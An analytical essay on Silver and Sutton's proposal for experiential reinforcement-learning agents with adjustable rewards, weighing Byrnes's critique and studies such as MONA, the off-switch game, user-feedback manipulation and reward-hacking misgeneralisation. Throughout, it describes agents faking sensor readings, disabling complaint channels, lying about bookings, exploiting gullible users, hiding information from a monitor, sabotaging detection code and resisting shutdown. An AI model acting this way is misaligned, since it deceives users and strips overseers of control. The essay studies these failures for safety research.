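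In one of their tests, an agent searched a set of rooms for an invisible goal. The goal stayed in one place for 200 attempts, called a "lifetime". The researchers then moved it and started again with an untrained agent. Agents received a true reward for reaching the goal, but they learned only from the lower-level reward. The upper level adjusted the lower-level reward so that agents would collect as much true reward as possible over a lifetime. The equations have the same form as the two above, with the total true reward over a lifetime in place of the user's feedback.

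The learned reward encouraged agents to explore places they were uncertain about. It also transferred to other kinds of agents and to environments where the same actions had different effects, whereas policies copied from trained agents did not transfer well. Zheng and colleagues say this is because a reward captures *what* an agent should try to do, while a policy captures *how* to do it. This is encouraging for Silver and Sutton, who want a user's goal to stay the same while the agent finds new ways to pursue it.

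*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes a more recent system. An outer loop generates reward functions, trains agents on them, and improves the functions based on how well those agents do on a separate set of problems. Over successive rounds, average scores rose on simulated household tasks and mathematics problems, and also on test problems that the outer loop had not used.

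So an outer loop can improve a reward function. But in both cases the researchers had a reliable measure of success for the upper level: whether an agent reached the goal, or whether an answer was right. Silver and Sutton would use a person's satisfaction instead, which is much harder to trust. Zheng and colleagues could also discard an agent and start a new lifetime as often as they liked, but a user's agent would have to learn its reward function within one human life, and some of its mistakes would be permanent.

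The need for data is another constraint. Saxena and colleagues' method improves on earlier ones, but it still needs roughly four times as many samples to halve its error. That is tolerable in a simulator, but less so when the samples come from weeks of a person's life.

### The risks and benefits for safety

Silver and Sutton write that experiential learning "will increase certain safety risks", using "will" where they often use "may" elsewhere. They say that an agent that acts by itself for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in, and so requires "a high bar of trust and responsibility". Moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may also make an agent harder to interpret. They also mention lost jobs and a greater danger of misuse.

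The features that are supposed to make these agents powerful also give people fewer chances to step in and make the agents' reasoning harder to read. Developers could therefore reduce these risks only by giving up some of that power, for instance by making an agent stop for approval or think in plain language.

Silver and Sutton also see three possible benefits for safety. The first is that an experiential agent can adapt. A fixed system may carry on as before when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, while a system that keeps learning can notice and adjust. Perhaps more importantly, they think, the agent could notice when its own behaviour was causing concern or distress, and change it. But responding well is harder than noticing. Fraudsters are often very good at spotting a victim's unease, and an agent that spots it might stop or might just offer reassurance, depending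 on what its reward favours.

People could also correct a wrong reward before the harm spread. Silver and Sutton use philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the agent's goal before "paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources". They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. For instance, a manager who paid programmers by the line would soon receive very long programs and reconsider how to pay them.

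This would help with a visible failure like the boat race, but less with one like the coin game, where the reward needed no correcting. It also depends on the agent allowing the correction, and Steven Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a sufficiently capable agent would plan to prevent it.

The remaining benefit is that physical experience takes time. Even if an AI system designs a drug, doctors still have to run trials. Silver and Sutton suggest that this "may provide a natural brake" on how fast AI could improve itself. That is plausible for medicine and materials, but much less so for mathematics and software, where an agent can act and see the result almost at once. AlphaProof, for example, produced a hundred million proofs without a laboratory. *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025), the abstract of a talk in Cambridge, gives another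 example, a system called DiscoRL that discovered better reinforcement-learning algorithms than any that humans had designed. An AI system that improves itself would be doing this kind of work, so the brake is weakest on self-improvement, which is what people would most want to slow.

### How confident they are

Silver and Sutton are far more confident about what these agents will be able to do than about whether people can control them. They believe today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for such agents, and they write that experiential learning "will unlock unprecedented capabilities". They present the reward scheme as one approach that may make AI steerable, and add that there may be others. They think people can "often" correct a misaligned reward step by step, but concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

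That concession is easy to make, because nobody could guarantee perfect alignment, and people manage without it when they set goals for each other. The important question is how bad the imperfections would be. A fitness agent that slightly overvalues steps is a nuisance, but a similar error could be disastrous in an agent that runs a power grid. Silver and Sutton don't estimate how large the errors might be or how often correction would fail. The people they thank for comments on the chapter include Rohin Shah, one of DeepMind's alignment leaders, though that doesn't mean he endorsed the scheme.

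Silver put his doubts more plainly on DeepMind's own podcast on 10 April 2025. The presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent aiming to minimise her resting heart rate would soon find that zero was a good score. According to the transcript in *DeepMind*, Silver replied that people could give feedback when they started to feel uncomfortable, and the system would change its mixture of signals. But he added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and said it would take an enormous amount of research to make this kind of thing safe. He also said "We're not there yet" after explaining how the idea would deal with paperclips.

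His reply is reasonable for harms that come on gradually, such as tiredness or anxiety. But it doesn't deal with the harm Fry described, because a user whose heart has stopped can't give feedback.

Silver still hoped that some versions of the idea would be "more adaptive and therefore safer than what we have today". In the same answer, he described the system's overall goal as supporting human well-being, whereas in the chapter's footnote it is the user's feedback. The two goals differ whenever someone is happy with something that is bad for them. Silver said in 2025 that he had a promising direction for a technical solution but not yet a method.

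Silver was much less tentative about whether the agents would come. In the abstract for his Cambridge talk on 13 November 2025, he called the transition to the era of experience "inevitable". He and Sutton had written that a safe transition would surely require further research, but they had not said that anyone should wait for the results before building the agents. Silver's company dates from the same month as the talk.

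## Whether adjustable rewards would keep a capable agent safe

Silver and Sutton's main safety claim is that people could correct a bad reward function step by step, before it did serious harm. Anyone who relies on this is relying on five things:

1. Harm shows up in people's reactions while there is still time to undo it.
2. Those reactions reach the reward function undistorted.
3. The agent lets people change its reward.
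4. At least one of the available reward functions is safe to give to a very capable agent.
5. People correct the reward faster than the agent does damage.

A fitness app that nags too much easily meets all five conditions. Steven Byrnes, who has worked full-time for years on aligning this kind of agent, thinks a much more capable agent would not meet them. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, published in April 2025, he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will come from reinforcement learning more than from language models. But he expects their plan to produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates with people only as long as that benefits it and then turns on them. He says alignment researchers already understood the flaws in such plans in 2011.

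### Faults that feedback does fix

Byrnes begins by conceding that "the usual agent debugging loop" works very well today. Developers train an agent and watch what it does. If they dislike the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. This would have dealt with the boat that drove in circles, for example, because a designer could have added waypoints along the course.

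OpenAI went through this loop publicly in the same month. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and congratulating someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The speed of that correction supports Silver and Sutton, but the way OpenAI made it does not. The company explained afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had gone well, and OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. So the ratings, the closest thing here to the feedback in Silver and Sutton's scheme, helped cause the fault. OpenAI's staff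 fixed it by relying on public complaints and their own judgement, neither of which was part of the reward. The model also did nothing to stop them from replacing it.

Another reason flattery is an easy case is that anyone who reads the answers can see it. Other harms are harder to notice early. A user might be delighted for years with an adviser that slowly makes them unable to decide anything alone, and an agent that runs a power grid could do all its damage in an afternoon.

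The person giving the feedback may also not be the person harmed. Byrnes imagines a user who asks for help learning Spanish over five years. A very capable agent might copy itself, earn or steal money around the world, and spend it on tutors or bribing the examiner. The user would see excellent marks. Silver and Sutton write of "indications of human concern", which could include the victims' concern, but the feedback they describe in their reward scheme comes from the user.

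### A plan that wins on every measure

In the fitness example, after the user complained, the reward became 0.1 for each thousand steps and 1 for each hour of sleep, up to eight hours. The agent then chose plan A, a sensible day, over plan B, which included long walks before dawn. Now suppose the agent becomes more capable and thinks of plan D. It has the user's tracker strapped to a machine that shakes paint tins (an idea borrowed from Byrnes), alters the sleep log, and locks the user out of their calendar until they give it full marks. The numbers are again invented.

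| | Recorded steps (thousands) | Recorded sleep (hours) | Reward | Recorded rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 8 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 8 |
| **Plan B** | 20 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| **Plan D** | 30 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

The user really walked two thousand steps and slept for six hours, which would have earned 6.2.

Changing the weights can't help, because D has more recorded steps and sleep than A or B and so beats both under any positive weights. A neural network could learn to distrust a reading of 30,000 steps, but the agent could then shake the tracker more gently. With 12,000 recorded steps, D would still score 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 and win. A reward function that receives only the readings gives a faked good day the same reward as a real one with the same readings.

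The upper level, which is supposed to catch such mistakes, makes this one worse. The Bradley–Terry formula that turned the user's complaint into new weights now gives a roughly 94 per cent probability that the user prefers D to A. The recorded ratings match this prediction, so there is no error for training to correct.

More sensors would make cheating harder, and a second person who visited the user would expose plan D at once. Developers have many such options, which are probably enough for a weak agent. But a more capable agent could try to get around each check. Byrnes points out that the same applies to signs of distress and happiness. If the reward depends on these signs, an agent can increase its reward by changing how people behave or by interfering with the measurements.

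One commenter on his post found examples like this unrealistic. An agent learns its values while it is still too weak to force anyone to do anything, the commenter argued, so attempts at force would earn bad ratings and the agent would learn to avoid them. Byrnes replied with a comparison to chess. A program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still discovers when to sacrifice it. He expects a good learning algorithm to keep exploring in the same way and to discover when force starts to work.

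His reply shows only that early lessons don't always last. People often keep habits from childhood that no longer serve them.

### What happened when models trained on users' approval

Agents can distort feedback without threatening anyone, by telling people what they want to hear. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a language model learns to do this. Anca Dragan, now at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the paper.

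They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used about 128,000 opening situations, covering therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice about risky decisions, and political questions.

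Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking tests, the software for buying tickets failed, and simulated users gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that it had made the booking. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

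The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users gullible. The model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

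Two obvious remedies did less than the researchers expected:

- **Adding safety training.** Even when examples of safe behaviour made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. The model's scores on the standard tests improved, which made it look safer than it was.
- **Removing bad conversations.** Another model screened out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. But in the booking tests, the model stopped lying about bookings and did more to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

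These experiments have clear limits. The users were language models following instructions, and the researchers call the set-up for advice about risky decisions unrealistic. They also tried to train for results up to ten steps ahead, but the training was too unstable to make the model more manipulative.

Silver and Sutton could also answer that their agent would not learn from ratings alone. A grounded reward based on the airline's records would have exposed a false booking immediately, which is an advantage over thumbs-up ratings. But the agent would still have a reason to please the user. If the agent talks a user out of a trip and the user reports being satisfied, the upper level may learn to reward talking people out of trips.

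Their other safeguard is to ask people for their opinions after the results are known. The tests with risky decisions come close to this, because the simulated users acted on the advice before giving their later ratings. When the harmful choice felt good at first, the ratings rose, and the model learned to leave out the long-term dangers. Waiting for results protects people only if the harm appears before they give their ratings.

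### An agent that plans around correction

An agent could spoil the information that people use to correct it, but Byrnes's main argument is that a sufficiently capable agent would also protect itself from correction. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch from home. Similarly, an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down or edit it might prepare by hiding what it is doing, collecting resources, or copying itself to other computers.

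Some arithmetic shows where the incentive comes from. When the fitness agent's reward counted only steps, plan B earned 20 a day and plan A earned 8. Suppose the agent looks 100 days ahead, counts every day equally, and judges the future by its present reward.

- If the user complains after three days and the agent switches to A, the total is 3 × 20 + 97 × 8 = 836.
- If the agent spends the first day disabling the complaint button and earns nothing that day, the total is 99 × 20 = 1,980.

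This difference affects an agent's behavior only once the agent can predict the complaint and knows how to prevent it. Weak agents can do neither, so a long record of correcting them successfully is little evidence of what would happen with a strong one. Byrnes therefore expects developers to see years of impressive demonstrations and rising profits before the danger appears rather suddenly. He thinks they would probably train away any early warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, and believe they had solved the problem.

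Silver and Sutton's footnote suggests a partial solution. If the agent's overall objective is good feedback, and the reward for steps and sleep is only a means to it, the agent has no reason to resist new weights that would please the user more, and might even have a reason to suggest them. But it would also have a reason to take control of the feedback, as in plan D, so small corrections would be easier to make but the most important one would not.

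A better answer may be to build an agent that is unsure what its goal should be. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues analysed such an agent in a 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and giving up is worth 0. If the user knows whether the plan is good and can stop it, letting the user decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent does best by leaving the off switch alone, because it can learn from the user's decision whether the plan is good.

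This result weakens as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.7. If the user also makes the wrong decision one time in 20, letting the user decide is worth about 9.4, so the agent does better by ignoring the user. A confident but mistaken agent would also ignore the user, when people most need to stop it.

The chapter's reward scheme contains no such uncertainty, because the lower level maximises whatever number the reward network produces. Silver and Sutton could add it without giving up grounded rewards, but they would have to make the agent treat the reward as evidence about what the user wants and keep the agent from becoming overconfident.

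### A correct reward may still teach the wrong goal

Byrnes also argues that agents of this kind may suffer from goal misgeneralisation even with a good reward function. Such an agent judges a plan by its value function, because the reward arrives only after the agent has acted. The value function roughly matches the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ when the agent thinks of something new, as its makers hope it will.

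Learning usually corrects an agent's overestimate of a plan's reward, because the agent tries the plan, earns less than expected and lowers its estimate. Byrnes worries about plans that leave no opportunity for this correction, such as escaping to another computer or rewriting the reward function.

As an example, he notes that many people avoid addictive drugs although their brains would find them highly rewarding. Some people with alcoholism even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function. This is wise from the person's point of view, but if a programmer had chosen that reward function, the agent would have overruled the programmer's choice.

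He also asks why such an agent would care about people at all. Seeing a man queue for ice cream teaches someone how to get ice cream, but doesn't make them want any. Similarly, an agent could understand perfectly what people feel without being moved by it. Most humans have inborn social drives that make them care. Language models get something similar from human text, because their first stage of training turns what they read directly into behavior. An agent that learned almost entirely from its own experience would have neither source of kindness.

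This argument is persuasive for an agent that starts from nothing, but less so for one that starts as a language model. Silver and Sutton allow for the second kind, since they say an agent might use a language model's computations to choose its actions. It would then matter how much of the kindness in human text survives years of training for reward.

An experiment published in August 2025 gives some reason for concern. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing an answer with keywords that a grader was looking for. The model then behaved badly in unrelated ways, including trying to avoid being shut down.

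In November, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic test. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. After ordinary training on human ratings of chats, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

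The Anthropic team also found a surprisingly simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the cheating mostly did not lead to other bad behaviour. So a reward that a model can cheat need not make it behave badly elsewhere, though correcting the faults people can see may leave others in place.

### Rewarding only what people can foresee

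If long-term planning gives an agent a reason to tamper with its reward, developers could train it to look only one step ahead. A Google DeepMind team tried this in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a few months before Silver and Sutton released their chapter. The paper's senior author is Rohin Shah, whom Silver and Sutton thank for comments.

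An ordinary agent chooses actions for the reward they will bring over many steps. At each step, a MONA agent chooses the action that maximises only:

reward now + approval now

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made before seeing the results. The agent can still contribute to a long plan, but only if the plan looks good to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing now from preparing a trick that benefits it five steps later.

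The researchers compared the two methods in three small tests and gave both the same information about the agent's behaviour:

- **Programming.** A version of Google's Gemini wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases, but not for thorough ones. The ordinary agent learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. It earned high rewards but did badly on proper tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned less reward and wrote better programs.
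- **Loans.** The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality indicated it every time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor noticed nothing. The MONA agent did about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
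- **Boxes.** An agent in a simple grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. A camera ended the game when it recorded a box going in. The agent that planned far ahead pushed one box in front of the camera and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed a single box into the hole, as its designers intended.

The camera test is a small version of plan D, and MONA prevented the tampering without anyone having to notice it. The evidence is still limited. The language-model tests had only two steps each, and the researchers told the programming model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't stop single-step tricks, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. It also doesn't prevent an agent from scheming for reasons other than reward.

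In a version of the loan test that bears directly on grounded rewards, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with a measured outcome. A fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and made a decision, and the agent earned approval according to how that decision turned out. The cheating came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to people, not on what it brings about.

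Silver and Sutton recommend almost the opposite of MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose. They object to judging actions in advance because it confines an agent to ideas that people already appreciate, which is why Farquhar and colleagues want to do it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. They say that MONA would have made AlphaGo's move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to find, and they don't recommend it for today's systems.

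Judging results has advantages for safety. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing raters a simulation of what an answer would lead to. A rater who knows the outcome can see through flattery because it takes only one step, but tricks that take several steps can corrupt the outcome itself.

Having the agent plan only a moderate distance ahead may be a compromise. In the grid, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent planned. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed at the task, but one that looked somewhat further could succeed without blocking the camera. But the researchers could find this middle range only because they knew what cheating looked like and how many moves it took. Nobody would know that for an agent in the real world. The middle range would also be far shorter than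 the months or years over which Silver and Sutton want their agents to plan.

Byrnes considers MONA too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that AGI probably requires long-term goals, but he says so with regret.

### Is there a safe reward to choose?

Even if people give honest feedback and the agent accepts correction, the upper level still has to find a safe reward function, and Byrnes doubts that it could. He pictures the scheme as two buttons, "good" and "bad", that control the weights on a hundred measurements such as body mass index, company profits and likes. He calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of weights would make a powerful agent dangerous, a clever way of choosing between them wouldn't help.

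Byrnes admits that the chapter is vague and that he may have misread it. Silver and Sutton's reward network could represent far more than a hundred weights. To support his claim that every option is bad, Byrnes invites readers to write down a reward function and promises to show how an agent could game it. He may find a way to game every proposal, but many failed proposals would not prove that a safe reward function is impossible.

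Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, partly because some people are both very capable and kind. His *Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as evidence that a reward system can produce agents who are not ruthless, and recommends studying how those instincts work. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) calls for more researchers to work on the problem. The signals Silver and Sutton list come mostly from outside the agent, whereas Byrnes suspects that the human brain's rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, and nobody yet knows how to copy this.

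A more modest version of his argument is harder to answer. An agent could have either a safe reward function or one that would lead it to seize power once it could. As MIRI argues about safety tests, an agent with no chance to seize power may behave well under both, so the user will give both the same ratings. The upper level then has no information to distinguish them, even if the safe one is available.

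Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to be less pessimistic. Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's habits during training, but that the agent doesn't necessarily come to value reward itself. A trained agent might therefore leave its tracker alone even if tampering would bring a higher score. But a later note limits the essay to agents that learn without a model of the world, and Silver and Sutton want agents that use such a model to predict consequences, including their own reward.

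Byrnes agrees with part of this. In his discussion with commenters, he says that an agent rewarded through a button on the wall would probably value having the button pressed. It might refuse to bypass the button by cutting into the wires, just as people refuse addictive drugs, but it would still have a reason to seize the button. An agent that cares about something other than reward is safe only if that thing is compatible with human control.

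Byrnes has not softened his view. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), which is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), opens with an imaginary optimist who accuses him of ignoring evidence from humans and language models.

### Sutton's answer

Sutton replied to the critique on X by 25 April 2025, and Byrnes responded with his own thread. The critique also quotes a talk in which Sutton said the AIs that people fear "don't even exist yet" and asked whether the threat came from them or from people's habit of distrusting outsiders.

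Byrnes answers that Sutton confidently predicts the abilities of future AI, so he can hardly rule out reasoning about its motives. Byrnes also thinks distrust is sometimes right. For example, Native Americans who helped European settlers could have traded with them to everyone's benefit, but many settlers found it more profitable to take their land.

In a 2023 discussion covered by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Sutton argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Someone who holds that view, and who expects AI to be humanity's successor, has less reason to mind if an agent escapes correction. But that doesn't show the correction would work. Silver can't easily use the same defence, because he signed the statement on extinction and said the scheme was meant to support human well-being. Byrnes asks him to write out the reward function as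 a sketch of a program, so that other researchers can look for ways to game it.

### Could companies avoid solving the problem?

The most interesting objection from Byrnes's commenters is that companies will have to deal with reward hacking before they can build anything very dangerous. One commenter imagines a million AI researchers whose reward favours papers that look good but are wrong. Their work would be useless and progress would stall, so the company would have to find a lasting solution to make its AI useful, and that solution would also make the AI safe.

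Byrnes replies with a business example. An owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press its reward button if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner waits a year before pressing the button and uses that time to check for crimes and other tricks. The owner can do this without understanding how the AI made the money, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The company would have a very profitable product, with an AI that is trying to get the button pressed, until the AI became capable enough to take the button.

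Each argument holds for a different kind of work. Customers notice when software crashes, so companies have to correct rewards that produce bad software. Byrnes points out that alignment research is much harder to check. Experts have disagreed about it for years, so some of them must have found wrong arguments convincing. An AI rewarded for persuading them might do so without being right.

Another commenter argued that the danger depends on when reward hacking becomes unmanageable. If this happens before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to work on the problem while their systems are still fairly weak. If reward hacking stays manageable until AI is far better than human researchers, AI may be able to help solve it. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can help build more powerful systems faster but nobody can trust its work on alignment. Another reply was that companies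 have so far learned little from their failures.

### Whether physical experiments would slow things down

The whole scheme depends on people having enough time. Silver and Sutton suggest that the slowness of physical experiments may act as a natural brake on self-improvement, and a simple formula shows when it would:

speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*) / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of a project's time spent waiting for the physical world, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes the rest of the work. If *s* is 100, a drug project that spends 80 per cent of its time waiting for trials would go only about 1.25 times as fast overall, while a software project that spends 5 per cent of its time waiting would go about 17 times as fast.

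AI research is much more like the software project. Training runs take time and chips are scarce, but a company can buy more chips or find a method that needs fewer. A chip shortage might slow self-improvement considerably, but companies are working hard to overcome it, and it is a different constraint from the one Silver and Sutton describe.

Physical experience also slows the people who are supposed to correct the agent. Users can't report how well they slept until the next morning, and GPT-4o's users needed a few days to show OpenAI what was wrong. An agent that took one action every second would take about 350,000 actions in four days. In medicine, the agent would have to wait for patients too, but in research done entirely on computers only the overseers are slow, and people outside the company may have nothing to react to until the new system is finished.

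## Silver's company and its plan to observe agents in simulation

Silver has left DeepMind, and his company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to train agents in simulated worlds. Agents there can gain experience as fast as computers can generate it, without waiting for slow physical experiments. Silver argues that simulation also helps with safety, because researchers can see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones, before it has any contact with real people.

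### The superlearner

The company's stated mission is to make "first contact with superintelligence". Silver wants to build what he calls a *superlearner*, a system that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. The company expects the superlearner to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them, according to an announcement by Google Cloud (2026), which supplies its computing power.

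Two of Silver's investors, Huang and Lin, describe the company's method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation". This is stricter than the method in Silver's 2025 chapter with Sutton, which allowed an agent to use a language model.

Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April, in the largest seed round in Europe. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, which valued the company at $5.1 billion (Cooley, *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing*, 2026). The British state also has a stake, through its Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank. The company still had no product in September, according to Constantin's *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (2026).

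That month Silver gave six new colleagues, four of them from DeepMind, the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). Two have backgrounds relevant to safety. Wojciech Czarnecki, who oversees the science team, studied how groups of agents learn to cooperate and compete. Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning, worked on the experiments in which a computer learned a reward function for agents searching a set of rooms. He was also one of the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Kahn takes his arrival as a sign that Ineffable will automate some of its own research.

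If so, the natural brake on self-improvement that Silver and Sutton hoped for in 2025 largely disappears. An AI system that looks for better ways to train agents in simulated worlds doesn't have to wait for patients or chemical reactions, so only the supply of chips limits it.

### What the company has said about safety

Ineffable appears to have published no safety plan. It has not publicly named any safety staff or said what would make it stop training an agent. Its self-description in the Google Cloud announcement does not mention safety. The six new cofounders' jobs include science, engineering, computing, fundraising and "mission acceleration", but none of their job descriptions includes safety. In November 2026 Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* listed three openings at the company, for research, its platform and "simulated universes".

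This is weak evidence about what happens inside the company. The same job board lists 11 to 50 employees, and in a company that small, people may work on safety without having it in their titles. Silver may also have a plan he hasn't published, but nobody outside can check it or notice if the company departs from it.

Silver's investors mostly vouch for his character. In a passage headed "Building this, safely", Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) argues that the technology's course depends heavily on who builds it and that Silver has thought carefully about the consequences, but it names no measures. Index Ventures' partners say in *The Superlearner* that they "pushed hard on governance" and came away satisfied. They don't repeat his answers, but they quote him as saying that the company "should be representing the best of humanity, for humanity."

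DeepMind's history is a reason to want more than this, since even the written conditions of its sale to Google did not last. Silver has more control over his company than DeepMind's founders had over theirs after the sale, but he has also raised $1.1 billion from investors who expect a return.

Sovereign AI (2026) offers Ineffable access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas, and a minister promises "the full support of the British state". The announcement mentions no safety conditions, although the government could have asked for some in exchange for its money and runs the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

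Hassabis's proposed standards body would not fill the gap either. It would test models shortly before release, and Ineffable has nothing to release. It would also use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. An agent that had never seen human language might fail every question on a benchmark written in English, even if it was extremely capable at other things.

### Where would the reward come from?

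In the 2025 chapter, the user's feedback, which is human data, shaped and corrected the reward. If the superlearner uses no human data, something else must shape and correct the reward, and neither Silver nor his investors seem to have said publicly what.

There are at least three candidates:

- **The designers write a reward for each simulated world.** They might give points for surviving or for finding a proof that a computer can check. This is how OpenAI's researchers ended up with a boat that drove in circles.
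- **The agent earns reward for learning.** It might, for example, get more reward the faster its predictions improve. Researchers call this curiosity, and it has helped agents explore games in which points are rare. But a curious agent has no particular reason to be gentle, since taking something apart is often a good way to learn about it.
- **An upper level learns the reward.** Oh's earlier work did this, and so did the agents that Czarnecki and his colleagues trained to play capture the flag in a video game. Those agents learned how much to value events such as picking up a flag, and the upper level favoured the values that won more matches. The researchers had still decided that winning was what counted.

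In all three cases the designers choose a measure of success before training starts, and no user is there to complain about it.

The two plans could still be compatible. Huang and Lin say that the ideas in the 2025 chapter guide the company as a "north star", and "no human data" may mean only that the agent has no human examples to imitate. The agent could acquire its abilities in simulation and start responding to users' feedback once it began working for people.

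On this reading of the plan, the agent would receive its first human complaint only after it had become very capable and had spent the equivalent of many lifetimes pursuing something else, which is when Byrnes expects an agent to resist correction. The agent would also start with no information about people. A superlearner would have to learn what distress is from its first few users, whereas a language model is trained on millions of descriptions of it.

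Silver could avoid this by putting simulated people into the worlds from the start and letting them give feedback. The obvious way to build them is with language models, which Williams and colleagues used to play the users in their tests of manipulation. But language models are trained on human text, so the company may have to choose between keeping its worlds free of human data and giving its agents simulated people to practise on.

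### What researchers could learn from watching

Simulation lets researchers look for bad behaviour without hurting anyone, provided the simulated agents can't suffer. If an agent starts to enslave its neighbours, researchers can stop the program, go back to the moment before, change one thing and run it again.

It also makes rare faults easier to find. Testers who gave the imaginary model Heron 3,000 tasks had about a 26 per cent chance of catching it tampering with its log. With 30,000 tasks, the chance is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰).

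Simulation is most valuable as a safe way to answer MIRI's objection that an AI with no real chance to seize power may behave well whatever its goals are. No responsible developer would give an AI that chance in the real world, but they can in a simulated one, and they can include weaker agents to stand in for humans living alongside a superintelligence. Silver is right to care about how an agent treats less intelligent ones, since that is the relationship people are worried about.

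DeepMind researchers tried a simple version in 2017. Joel Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering, in which each agent received a reward of 1 for every apple it picked up, and apples grew back after a while. The agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other player from the game for a short time. Firing brought no direct reward. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to shoot when apples were scarce, to keep the apples for themselves. Agents with larger neural networks, which could learn more complicated strategies, shot more often.

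In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted a third and earned more if both were nearby when it was caught. Larger networks led to *more* cooperation in this game.

Researchers learned something from these experiments about how agents treat each other, as Silver hopes to. But greater ability made agents more aggressive in one world and more cooperative in the other, depending on what the rules rewarded. An agent that behaves well in a simulation may be responding to the incentives there and have no concern for anyone.

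Suppose a strong agent earns 10 a day from its own land and another 3 by trading with a weaker neighbour, for a total of 13. If it seized the neighbour's land, it would gain 2 but lose the trade, for a total of 12. So it leaves the neighbour alone, and researchers could watch it do so a million times. Then it learns to make most of the neighbour's goods for itself, and the trade is worth only 1. The agent now earns 11 by leaving the neighbour alone, so it would do better to seize the land and earn 12.

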